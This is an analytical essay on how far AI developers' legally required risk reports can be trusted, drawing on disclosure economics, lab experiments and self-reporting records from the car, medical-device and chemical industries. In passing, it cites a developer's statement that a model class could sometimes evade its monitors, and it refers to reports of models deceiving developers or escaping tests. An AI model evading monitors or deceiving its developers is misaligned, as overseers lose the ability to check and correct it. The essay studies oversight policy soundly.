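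Relying on employees to expose lies also has a limit. Marinovic and Varas added a whistle-blower to their model, someone who can spend resources investigating the company and collects a reward for proving concealment. In this version, some concealment persists however large the penalty. If every company disclosed everything, investigating would never earn a reward, so the whistle-blower would stop and concealment would be safe again. This result applies better to journalists, campaigners and outside researchers, who have to spend time and money looking, than to an AI company's safety staff, who may learn of a danger simply by doing their jobs.

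Penalties elsewhere can be much larger. Marinovic and Varas give the example of the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to plead guilty and pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of a diabetes drug, after four employees had tipped off the government. If Halden faced a penalty of that size, the expected penalty would exceed its $5 million gain once the chance of detection rose above about one in 600.

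Few organisations treat the law purely as a cost, although the honesty condition assumes that they do. Many people obey a clear rule even when they could profit by breaking it, and a safety team may win an argument with the sales department more easily if it can point to a statute. A legal duty could therefore raise the rate of true warnings even where the fine is too small to matter. These models can't predict how large that effect would be at an AI company.

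### Could a duty to disclose discourage testing?

A company that must publish whatever it finds may decide to look less carefully. The idea goes back at least to *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984), which studied how decisions about testing and disclosure interact. In the model in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2012), a disclosure duty is clearly better for consumers if firms' knowledge stays the same. But firms learn more about their products' risks when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about unfavourable results, so society can be better off without the duty.

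Suppose that a thorough test of Tern costs Halden $500,000 and, by revealing faults early, saves it $2 million on average. Halden would then gain $1.5 million on average by running the test. But the test also has a 10% chance of revealing something alarming, and publishing that result would cost Halden $20 million in delays and lost sales. A duty to publish therefore adds an expected cost of $2 million, which turns the average gain into a loss of $500,000. Halden does better to skip the test, in which case neither it nor the public learns what the test would have revealed.

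In the first invented example, this would move developers from the second case towards the third, where they find fewer dangers. A warning would still be good evidence of danger, but silence would soon offer little reassurance. If the duty led developers to find fewer than about 46% of the dangers, silence would be less reassuring than it was when warnings were voluntary.

*Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) only partly supports this objection. Shavell concluded that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable, but that buyers may need to be free to stay silent. For instance, an oil company that suspects there is oil under a farm might not pay for a survey if it had to tell the farmer the result before buying the land. An AI developer is a seller, so Shavell's conclusion favours the duty.

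*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, however, finds that compulsory disclosure no longer produces the best possible outcome when owners already know more than buyers before investigating.

AI developers fit that description because their staff use a model for weeks and form a view of it before any formal test. A company that already suspects a problem has the most to lose from a test that would confirm it.

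The objection about testing also depends on who pays for the harm. In the working-paper version of their study, Polinsky and Shavell found that the choice between the two disclosure rules makes no difference under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm its product causes, even if it was careful. Such a firm gains nothing by hiding a risk it will have to pay for anyway. Under negligence, where a careful firm does not have to pay, the objection still holds. It would probably also hold under strict liability if a catastrophe caused more harm than the developer could pay for.

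Lawmakers can answer the objection by requiring the tests as well as the disclosure, so that Halden can't save money by skipping them. The EU does this directly in Article 55. California does it indirectly by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks, which leaves a company free to promise fewer tests.

How much a testing requirement helps depends on the quality of the tests. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose what information to produce, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. An AI developer runs this kind of test when it chooses its own threshold and reports that its model stayed below it. Making such tests compulsory would lead to more reported passes, but would not necessarily give the public more information.

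Confidential reporting may weaken a developer's incentive to avoid testing for risks. In the example, Halden loses $20 million because customers see the alarming result. If the result went only to officials, as the quarterly summaries of internal risks do, the loss might be much smaller and the test worth running. The public would then have to rely on officials to act on the result.

### Why a reassurance needs a check more than a warning does

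A developer usually loses by announcing that its model is dangerous and gains by announcing that it is safe, so false warnings are rarer than false reassurances, even when nobody checks either. The next invented figures again start from a 10% chance that the model is dangerous.

| Statement | How often developers make it about dangerous models | How often they make it about safe models | Chance of danger afterwards |
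|---|---|---|---|
| Warning against the developer's interest, unchecked | 30% | 1% | 77% |
| Reassurance, unchecked | 80% | 95% | 9% |
| Reassurance that has survived an independent check | 20% | 95% | 2% |

The developers in this example fail to warn about 70% of the dangerous models and call most of them safe. Their warnings are still believable because they have little reason to issue false ones. Their unchecked reassurances lower the reader's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10% to 9%, because they would say much the same about a dangerous model. In the last row, an independent check exposes three-quarters of the false reassurances, which makes the remaining reassurances useful to the reader.

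OpenAI's statement that models of GPT-6 Astra's class could sometimes evade its monitors resembles the first row. If OpenAI had instead written that Astra could not evade the monitors, readers would have needed to know who had tried to make Astra evade them and how hard they had tried.

A warning also needs less evidence than a reassurance. A single example can prove that a model is capable of something dangerous, and the developer can show that example to an official in private. To prove that a model is safe, the developer would have to rule out every prompt, tool and combination of agents that might bring out a dangerous capability. Even a sincere reassurance therefore depends on how thoroughly the developer searched, which outsiders find hard to judge from a summary.

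A legal duty can bring out warnings that a developer would rather have kept to itself, which are the easiest for readers to believe without a check. It can do much less for a reassurance, because the honesty condition fails whenever a developer has much to gain from hiding a danger and little chance of being caught. Silence under a duty to report works as a reassurance, so it has the same weakness.

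### Warnings that serve the developer

Critics of AI companies often object that warnings can serve the companies' interests. A claim that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises it to anyone who wants a capable model. A claim that AI could cause a catastrophe might persuade lawmakers to adopt rules that a large company can afford and its smaller rivals can't. If so, false warnings could be common, and a reader who trusted them would overestimate the danger. In the first invented example, developers warned about 30% of safe models, and a warning raised the chance of danger only from 10% to 16%.

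The objection is sound for some warnings. Crawford and Sobel's theory suggests how to treat them, because it also applies when a developer wants a stricter response than officials would choose. Suppose the developer in the cheap-talk example wanted a response 10 points stricter, not 10 points milder. It would say "high" for any risk above 30 and "low" otherwise. "High" would then cover a range of 70 points and convey little, while "low" would be more informative. Officials therefore need to know whether a developer wants a stricter or milder response than they do before they can decide which of its statements to trust, and the same developer's preference may differ between hacking and monitoring.

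Warnings about dangerous capabilities, such as OpenAI's "critical" cyber rating for Astra, are the easiest to use as advertising. Warnings that a model deceives its developer or escapes from tests are harder to use this way, and warnings about a company's own mistakes are harder still. For example, a report that staff ignored an alert for three weeks makes the company look careless and doesn't suggest that its model is powerful.

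The regulatory motive is harder to rule out. A company that wants stricter rules could gain from reports of deception and escape as well as from reports of hacking. But it can usually argue for them with general statements about the technology, without admitting its own failure and risking an investigation or a lawsuit. A specific, embarrassing admission is therefore better evidence than a general prediction of catastrophe, even from a company that campaigns for regulation.

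A legal duty could make self-serving warnings less common in three ways. First, a company can be liable for exaggerating a risk under rules against false statements, although someone would have to discover the exaggeration, and a claim that a model "might" pose a catastrophic risk is hard to prove false. Second, fixed deadlines and required contents make it harder for a company to time a warning for a product launch. Third, customers don't see confidential filings, so a warning in a quarterly summary to Cal OES has almost no value as advertising, though it could still influence officials who help shape the rules.

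The law can also attach burdens to a warning. A high danger rating can commit a developer to extra safeguards and expose it to accusations like those over GPT-5.3-Codex. These burdens discourage developers from exaggerating danger, which makes their warnings more believable, but they also give a developer with a real danger another reason to rate it lower. If they moved developers from the voluntary rates in the first example to warning about 30% of dangerous models and 1% of safe ones, a warning would raise the chance of danger to 77%, but silence would still leave it at 7%.

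## Do readers draw the right conclusions from disclosures and from silence?

The calculations in the last section assume that readers weigh each statement correctly. Economists have tested that assumption by paying people, mostly students, to play games in which one player knows a number and another has to guess it. Many guessers were too trusting when the other player said nothing or hid the number in a long message.

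### Silence in the laboratory

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the unravelling argument that buyers should treat a seller's silence as the worst possible news. A sender saw a secret number and either showed it to a receiver or kept quiet. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for closer guesses, while senders earned more for higher guesses, whatever the number was. A high number therefore stood for good news, such as a clean safety test.

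Senders showed high numbers and hid low ones, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the hidden ones. If unravelling had worked, every sender with more than the lowest number would have shown it, and receivers would have made the lowest guess when a sender stayed silent. How much senders hid was closely linked to what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average.

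When receivers learned the true number after every round, play moved much closer to full disclosure. A VoxEU column on the experiment concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

The game resembles a transparency report more than an incident report, because the players knew there was a number to hide. But a company that reports no incidents may have had none, so a reader who always assumed the worst would often be wrong.

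### Long reports that hide bad news

A law can require developers to report more easily than it can stop them from writing confusing reports. The same three economists tested the effect of confusing reports in an experiment, *Complex Disclosure* (2018). One player, the sender, had to report a secret number from 1 to 10 truthfully but could choose to split it into as many as 20 numbers. A computer then picked random whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number. A 3 could appear simply as 3, or as 7, −5, 9 and −8. Another player, the receiver, had 60 seconds to guess the total.

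Each player could earn up to 110 units a round, worth about 73 cents. The receiver earned less the further the guess was from the secret number, and the sender earned less the further the guess was from 10. In the main sessions, 294 people played 30 rounds each. They were given a random role each round and learned the secret number after it ended.

Senders used short reports, of five numbers or fewer, less than half the time. Most senders whose secret number was 1 or 2 chose the full 20 numbers, while most with a 9 or 10 sent a single number. Receivers guessed 1.18 too high on average when the secret number was 1, and about 0.4 too low when it was 10. The computer entered a random guess for any receiver who ran out of time, but without those guesses the average error for a 1 was still 0.95. Part of that error arose because nobody could guess below 1, so any wrong guess was too high.

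Senders profited from hiding low numbers. Measured from the lowest possible payoff, senders with a 2 earned 71% more than they would have if receivers had always guessed correctly. Senders with a 10 earned only about 4% less, so they had little reason to mind that others were hiding low numbers.

Most players understood what long reports usually meant. After the last round, the researchers asked them what the average secret number had been behind reports of different lengths. For reports of 16 to 20 numbers, their answers were too low, but their guesses during the game had been too high:

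| Reports of 16 to 20 numbers | Average |
|---|---|
| What players afterwards believed the secret number had been | 2.5 |
| Actual secret number | 3.6 |
| What receivers guessed during the game | 4.2 |

Overconfidence may explain the difference. A receiver who quickly adds up 20 numbers and gets 7 should suspect a mistake, because senders with a 7 seldom send such long reports. But someone who trusts their arithmetic will guess 7 anyway. Of the people tested on four similar sums, 42% thought they had got them all right, and 34% had. Jin and colleagues attribute the wrong guesses to both overconfidence and naivety about senders' motives, though they emphasized overconfidence in an earlier version of their paper.

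Feedback helped receivers less with longer reports than with silence. In the first ten rounds, receivers of longer reports earned about 18% less than they could have by making the best single guess for a report of that length. In the last ten rounds, the gap was about 13%, but they still overestimated the hidden numbers. Senders also learned, and hid a 1 in longer and longer reports as the game went on.

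An AI developer could do something similar by accurately reporting an alarming result deep inside a long technical document. But length alone doesn't prove that a company has bad news, and a company could hide more with a one-page risk summary than with a long one. Splitting up a number in the game served no honest purpose, whereas a fair account of how a model behaved in hundreds of tests may have to be complicated. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, point out that managers sometimes use complex disclosures to inform investors and sometimes use them to obscure the facts.

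### When admitting a bias makes advice worse

When a large developer discloses that no outside evaluators assessed its model, readers learn that the company evaluated its own product. Like clients who learn that their financial adviser earns a commission, they should treat the company's conclusions with more caution.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. People generally did not discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the adviser's conflict. Disclosure could also make advisers more biased. They felt it gave them moral permission to exaggerate, and those who expected listeners to discount their advice also had a strategic reason to do so.

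*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, includes an experiment in which advisers recommended sale prices for houses to people with less information. Advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed their conflict of interest, and the researchers found little or no sign that recipients discounted the advice more after a disclosure. Sunita Sah repeated the experiment in 2019 and found the same.

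However, Sah and Feiler (2020), in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal*, list several experiments in which disclosure improved the advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that experiments with favourable results often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

That objection seems relevant to AI companies, where bias may be hard to see. A safety team that has worked on a model for a year might sincerely interpret ambiguous test results in its favor. SB 53's ban on false statements addresses deliberate exaggeration more than this kind of sincere optimism.

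### What the public thinks of AI companies' motives

Surveys suggest that many Americans distrust AI companies' motives, though they measure this only indirectly. The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 American adults on 18 and 19 June for its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), with a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| What are the regulations that AI companies have proposed mainly designed to do? | Benefit the companies, 43%; protect the public, 9%; both equally, 15%; not sure, 33% |
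| "Who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" | US government, 30%; Anthropic, 14%; not familiar enough to say, 56% |
| Who should generally have the final say in disputes over AI safety? | Government, 49%; AI companies, 15%; not sure, 35% |
| Should companies have to publish safety test results for their most powerful systems? | Support, 89% |
| Should independent evaluators have to review those systems before deployment? | Support, 89% |

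None of these questions covers whether people believe what a company reports about the dangers of its own model. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) describes the background to the survey as a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a new model. The question about trust was asked during that dispute, so the answers may reflect views of the dispute or of the government at the time. More than half of respondents offered no opinion.

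The last two rows are more relevant to the reporting laws. Each requirement has 89% support, so at least 78% of respondents must support both. Most people who want companies to publish their results therefore also want someone else to check the model. Gallup's research with the Special Competitive Studies Project also found majorities in favour of independent expert testing.

Trust may be falling. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans have become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Anthropic concluded from its own survey that Americans want accountability from the companies building AI. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic in November and December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. People could want accountability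 whether or not they trust these companies, and Anthropic has a stake in how the results are interpreted.

Distrusting companies in general protects readers from empty reassurances, but it can also lead them to dismiss a warning that a company had good reason to keep quiet.

### Are the warnings marketing?

The opinion piece *Why People Don't Trust AI and What to Do About It* argues for dismissing some warnings. It says leading AI companies have exaggerated the technology's dangers to make it seem extraordinarily powerful, for instance by comparing it to nuclear weapons. It also says that this has damaged trust in the whole field, and that public anger makes laws that hamper AI development more likely.

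The objection is fair when a warning is that vague, but the argument also gives a reason to doubt that the warnings are mere marketing. If they turn the public against AI and invite restrictive laws, they hurt the companies that issue them. Companies might still accept that harm to impress investors and business customers, or because they expect the laws to hurt smaller rivals more. In Verasight's survey, 43% chose an answer saying that companies' proposals mainly served the companies, and that answer also mentioned blocking competition.

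OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex a "High" cybersecurity rating in February 2026, a more specific warning that the two sides could interpret differently. A sceptic could point out that the label helped to advertise a coding model on inconclusive evidence, while a defender could reply that it exposed OpenAI to the Midas Project's accusation.

The attack on Hugging Face came five months later, in July. It involved other models, so it doesn't prove the rating right, but it does show that AI models' hacking ability had become a real danger, although the damage was nowhere near that of a nuclear weapon. Readers can't tell from the attack why OpenAI issued the warning, because a company can also use a true statement as advertising. But a reader who had dismissed such warnings because of the company's motives would have been less prepared for the attack.

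### Officials who read confidential filings

Journalists and rival companies are unlikely to notice if an official misreads a confidential summary of internal risks. By contrast, an outside group noticed that the risk tiers were missing from OpenAI's public documents.

The experiments suggest that officials will need to find out how often they are wrong. If SB 53 covers five to eight large developers, as Brookings roughly estimates, Cal OES will receive 20 to 32 quarterly summaries a year, more than the 15 or so reports each player read in the complexity game. Unlike those players, who learned the truth every time, Cal OES will seldom find out whether it was right. Officials could get some feedback by recording what they conclude from each summary and comparing it with whatever later emerges from an incident, an employee or a lawsuit.

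Having two or three officials judge the same summary separately might also help, because their disagreements could reveal a mistake. In the complexity game, the median guess was correct for every secret number, even though there were errors in the averages. But California's limits on access could keep the number of readers small.

An official could check each summary against the company's framework and ask about any missing test results. Assuming the worst about every long filing would not solve the problem. In the game, players' general beliefs about the longest reports were 1.1 too low on average, while receivers' guesses after reading them were only 0.6 too high. Receivers therefore did better by reading the report, despite their overconfidence.

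It is uncertain how much of this applies to expert regulators, who should be harder to fool. The players were at most 25 years old, had a minute for each guess and stood to earn less than a dollar from it. Officials can take days, consult specialists and send questions back to the company. They also deal with the same few developers repeatedly and can remember which ones misled them, whereas the players met anonymously.

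In other ways, the officials' task is harder. The players knew that every number from 1 to 10 was equally likely, that the sender knew the answer and that the report was true. An official reading a risk summary can't be sure how likely each level of risk is, whether the developer knows the actual level or whether the summary is true. Jin and colleagues also note that people tend to be more overconfident on harder tasks, and judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon is much harder than adding up 20 numbers.

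The same paper also cites evidence of costly mistakes outside experiments in which students play for small sums. In a study of 23,894 employees at an American company, most chose a health plan that was worse value than another on offer. Their extra spending came to 24% of the premiums for the plans they chose. These employees weren't experts either, so the study is only indirect evidence about regulators.

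The comparison with the players probably fits Cal OES better than the EU's AI Office, which can order an evaluation instead of guessing.

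## How truthful is compelled self-reporting in other industries?

For decades, American regulators have required companies that make cars, medical devices and chemicals to report dangers in their own products. In some cases, someone later compared the companies' records with their reports. Honda had left out more than half of the death and injury claims it was required to report, and chemical companies had failed to submit thousands of required risk studies. These cases are known because someone checked, so they can't be used to estimate how often companies in general report honestly. A randomised trial of pollution audits in India gives a better estimate, but only for one industry and one kind of report.

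### Honda's missing claims

The TREAD Act, a US law passed in 2000, created an early-warning system for car defects. Every three months, large manufacturers must give the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a list of every claim or notice they received about a death or injury, along with totals for complaints, warranty claims and property damage. Unlike an AI developer under SB 53, a car maker doesn't have to decide whether an event points to a catastrophic risk.

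Between July 2003 and June 2014, Honda reported 1,114 death and injury claims and failed to report 1,729, or 61% of the total, according to Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*. Eight of the unreported cases involved ruptured air bags made by Takata (Nawaguna, 2015). The rupturing air bags led to massive recalls, and the reporting system existed to reveal that kind of defect early.

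Honda blamed the omissions on mistakes. In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, it admitted that its staff had not properly entered the arrival dates of some claims and that coding problems had kept others out of its reports. It had also read the word "notice" too narrowly, excluding some documents from third parties. The order does not accuse Honda of hiding the claims on purpose. A regulator who saw only the quarterly reports could not have told whether Honda had a faulty database or was concealing claims, because the reports would have looked the same either way.

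NHTSA had suspected a problem years earlier. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) describes an unnamed manufacturer whose figures match Honda's. Two NHTSA employees called the manufacturer in late 2011 or early 2012 because its reports were inconsistent with deaths and injuries connected to an air bag recall. The manufacturer never fully explained the discrepancy, and NHTSA took no enforcement action until the manufacturer admitted the omissions in October 2014.

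WVPE reported that the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, accused Honda of under-reporting in an open letter that month. According to Automotive Fleet, the first doubts came from NHTSA's investigation of the Takata air bags, and an audit established the number of missing claims.

NHTSA could have found the claims itself. It had legal authority to inspect manufacturers' records but had never used it. The head of its defects office told the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General that the defects office relied on the "honor system". Its staff requested the documents behind manufacturers' figures about 23 times a year from 2006 to 2009, but four times a year from 2010 to 2014, as their workload grew. They also knew that some manufacturers wrote "strange odor" in reports to avoid the word "fire", which would have put the incident in a more alarming category.

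Honda paid $70 million, a record fine for NHTSA. Half was for the missing death and injury claims, or about $20,000 per claim, and half was for leaving out warranty claims and other information. Congress had capped the fine at $35 million for each series of violations, and the U.S. Department of Transportation asked for a cap of $300 million. NHTSA got an independent check on Honda's reporting only after 11 years of incomplete reports, when Honda had to pay for two outside audits and let the public read the results.

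Even accurate reports can fail if officials don't understand them. In June 2007, General Motors gave NHTSA a state trooper's report on a fatal crash that identified the car's ignition switch as a possible reason the air bags had not deployed. Two NHTSA staff members reviewed the report without noting the connection. General Motors did not begin its recall until 2014, and the switch has since been linked to more than 110 deaths. The agency had received data on the defect as early as 2003, but some of it lacked detail, and those who submitted it had categorized it inconsistently.

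### Cruise's incomplete crash report

On 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless taxi then struck her. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It failed to detect that she was trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over.

NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated vehicles. Cruise filed a report on a 2023 crash, but prosecutors said it left out that the taxi had moved again and dragged a pedestrian, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. A company can mislead a regulator by omission even if everything it does report is true.

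Cruise had the video of the crash, but the dragging happened on a public street and the victim survived, so Cruise could not keep it secret for long. Three weeks after the crash, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit and said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

Cruise paid fairly little in federal fines. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in September 2024 (Chapman 2024, *NHTSA*). In November, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay another $500,000 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors deferred the criminal case for three years (Claims Journal 2024). Officials gave the company credit for promptly investigating itself and offering to cooperate (Courthouse News, *Driverless car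 company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution*).

Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more. The company suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. California could revoke the permit because companies need the state's permission to run driverless taxis. SB 53 gives the state no similar permission to revoke for AI developers, though the EU's AI Office can withdraw a model.

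### Late reports and misfiled deaths

Medical device manufacturers file so many reports that researchers can look for patterns instead of relying on scandals. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) after learning that one of its devices malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* summarises a 2025 study of more than 4.4 million manufacturers' reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, the researchers compared the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

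| Time between the manufacturer's notice and its report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because the date was missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

The BMJ's headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports includes reports with unusable dates. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) quotes the study's more careful wording, that nearly a third of reports were "not demonstrably submitted" on time. About 600,000 reports, or 16% of those with usable dates, were definitely late, including 1,004 reports of deaths.

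Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about the highest-risk class of device were late, compared with 6.9% of those about the lowest-risk class.

The researchers couldn't determine why manufacturers reported late. BD, one of the manufacturers with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020. If so, BD had failed to recognise reportable events in its own files until the inspection prompted it to look, rather than knowingly withholding them. The review made BD's record more complete, but it also made BD look less punctual than a competitor that never reviewed its old files.

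In 2021, Philips recalled more than 15 million breathing machines because the foam inside them was breaking down. Journalists at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

Manufacturers can also file a report on time but in the wrong category. Researchers searched nearly three decades of device reports for phrases such as "patient expired" and read a sample of the matching reports that the reporter had not classified as deaths. They estimated that 17% of the deaths in the reports they identified, or about 31,552, were in other categories, such as injury or malfunction (*Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration* (2021)). The category matters because the FDA manually reviews every report marked as a death but doesn't have the staff to review most of the others (ICIJ, *Medical device-related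 deaths being ‘miscategorized’ in key US database, study finds*).

The FDA objected that a report containing the word "death" doesn't always belong in the death category, since many of the patients were already very ill. That is a fair point about individual reports. But under the FDA's own rule, manufacturers should use the death category even when they don't know the cause, so a patient's other illnesses don't automatically justify a different category.

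The researchers could detect these errors because the reports contained a written account as well as a category. California asks AI developers only for a "short and plain statement" of an incident, so an official has much less text to check the category against. Both studies cover only events that somebody eventually reported.

### An amnesty for overdue chemical studies

Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), a chemical company must immediately tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) about information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a substance presents a substantial risk, even if the company isn't sure that the risk exists. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) describes companies that discovered serious effects, weighed them against other evidence and wrongly concluded that they had nothing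 to report.

EPA responded by telling companies to consider certain findings for immediate reporting without further evaluation. For example, a company could not discount an increase in animal tumours by arguing that the rest of the evidence was reassuring, or that nobody was yet exposed to the chemical. This removed much of the judgment that had let companies stay silent. California's deception clause instead lets the developer decide whether an episode shows "materially increased" risk before reporting it.

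EPA also offered reduced penalties to companies that searched their old files and handed over any studies they should already have reported. A company would pay $15,000 for each study involving effects on humans and $6,000 for any other study, up to a total of $1 million. The law normally allowed penalties of up to $25,000 for each day of delay, and companies had complained that such fines discouraged them from searching their files at all. EPA warned that it would actively pursue violations by companies that didn't take part.

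Under the cap, a company would reach the $1 million maximum with 167 animal studies and pay nothing more for further ones. It had good reason to submit all its other overdue studies, because the programme protected it only for studies it submitted. Companies responded by submitting thousands of studies.

The programme was a success, but it also showed how poorly the reporting duty had worked since the late 1970s. Companies had kept thousands of studies in their files despite a legal obligation to report them and the threat of large fines. The programme made confessing cheaper and silence riskier at the same time, so we can't tell which change mattered more.

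The amnesty still relied on each company to search its own files. DuPont took part and settled with EPA in 1996, but it did not submit blood data it had collected in 1981 from pregnant workers and their babies. These data were the first direct human evidence that PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon products, could pass from mother to fetus. EPA first received them in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had found them while suing DuPont over contaminated drinking water.

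EPA had also failed to get the data by asking for it directly. According to its memorandum on the later settlement with DuPont, EPA asked the company in May 1997, under a hazardous waste permit, for "known toxicological information" about PFOA. DuPont replied a month later with some information but left out the 1981 data. EPA confirmed the omission only in 2004, once it knew what to look for. The AI Office's first requests for information have the same weakness, because a company can give an incomplete answer that looks complete.

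The memorandum also explains why a company facing a huge maximum penalty may pay less. DuPont was ready to argue that EPA already had similar data from animals, that the human data only confirmed them, and that the five-year time limit for penalties had expired. EPA thought it would probably win the main points but calculated what it could lose.

| Basis for the penalty | Amount |
|---|---|
| 1981 data: maximum for every day from June 1981 to March 2001 | $183.8 million |
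| 1981 data: maximum for days within five years of EPA's complaint | $16.6 million |
| 1981 data: whole period, at the lower rate for delays that had not directly disrupted EPA's work | $6.1 million |
| Settlement for all eight alleged violations | $10.25 million, plus environmental projects worth $6.25 million |

The amnesty weakened another part of EPA's case, the accusation that DuPont had failed to report that PFOA had contaminated local people's tap water. DuPont argued that EPA had waived its right to punish such failures during the audit programme, and a judge had trouble making sense of the programme's documents. A regulator that offers leniency in exchange for disclosure therefore has to word the offer carefully, or a company may use it to defend its failure to disclose information.

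The duty did produce some useful warnings. Auer, Kover and colleagues (2016), in *Toxic Substances*, write that substantial-risk reports brought PFOS, a related chemical used in stain repellents, to EPA's attention in the late 1990s. New studies showed that PFOS had serious effects on animals and was present in people and wildlife around the world. The manufacturer phased out production after discussions with EPA, and the agency then restricted the use of about 270 related chemicals. Auer and his co-authors are retired EPA managers, so they may view the programme favourably, but the reports plainly led to action. EPA had received more than 20,000 of them by 2016.

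### What happened when someone re-measured the pollution

Unlike these cases, an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows what would have happened to the same companies under a proper check. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 industrial plants. The plants already had to submit yearly pollution audits, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who risked losing the client by reporting too much pollution.

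The researchers left about half of the plants under this system. For the rest, they made several changes over two years:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements, without warning the auditors which ones.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

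Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the most important air pollutant in the study. The researchers' own teams measured the same pollution and found that 59% exceeded it. The false readings tended to cluster just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors chose a number that would satisfy the regulator.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems during the same period reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives mattered more than individual honesty.

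In a final survey, the plants with the new audits also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters accounted for most of the reduction. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity for extreme violations, so accurate reports now put the dirtiest plants at risk of these penalties.

This trial is the strongest evidence on what an independent check adds, because the researchers chose at random which plants got one. It also shows that an outside auditor is not enough. The auditors in the old system were third parties with legal duties, yet their reports were little more reliable than the plants' own word. AI developers also choose and often pay the people who test their models. The researchers introduced their changes together, so the trial can't show which had the largest effect, but it gives good reason to ask who hires a tester and whether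 anyone repeats the tests.

The result also depends on local conditions. Gujarat's audit market was unusually corrupt, and an AI evaluator with a reputation to protect might resist pressure better. But measuring dust from a chimney is much simpler than judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon, so a biased AI evaluator would have more room for interpretation.

More inspections don't always work, however. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, describes a related experiment that doubled the rate of government inspections at some Gujarat plants, with the extra visits assigned at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The regulator's usual inspections went to plants it already suspected, and the researchers estimate that these visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. Random checks are good for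 measuring how truthful reports are, but a small agency that wants to reduce harm may do better by following up suspicions, which it can do only if someone gives it reasons to be suspicious.

### When confessing goes with better behaviour

American research on environmental violations supports a more hopeful view of self-reporting. Since 1995, EPA has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) compared facilities that used this policy with similar ones that did not. The facilities that self-reported later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less often, which Toffel and Short considered justified by the improvement.

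These companies chose to report their violations, and they may already have decided to manage their pollution better before doing so. Statistical matching can't rule that out. The study therefore shows that voluntary reporting can identify companies worth trusting, at least under this policy, but it doesn't show that forcing companies to report would make them improve.

Two other studies by Short and Toffel show that official scrutiny makes self-reporting work better. *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010) found that facilities were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, and less likely when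 they had a poor record or had made the promise under an explicit threat. Voluntary honesty and inspections thus seemed to support each other, though inspections did the least to make companies with the worst records keep their promises.

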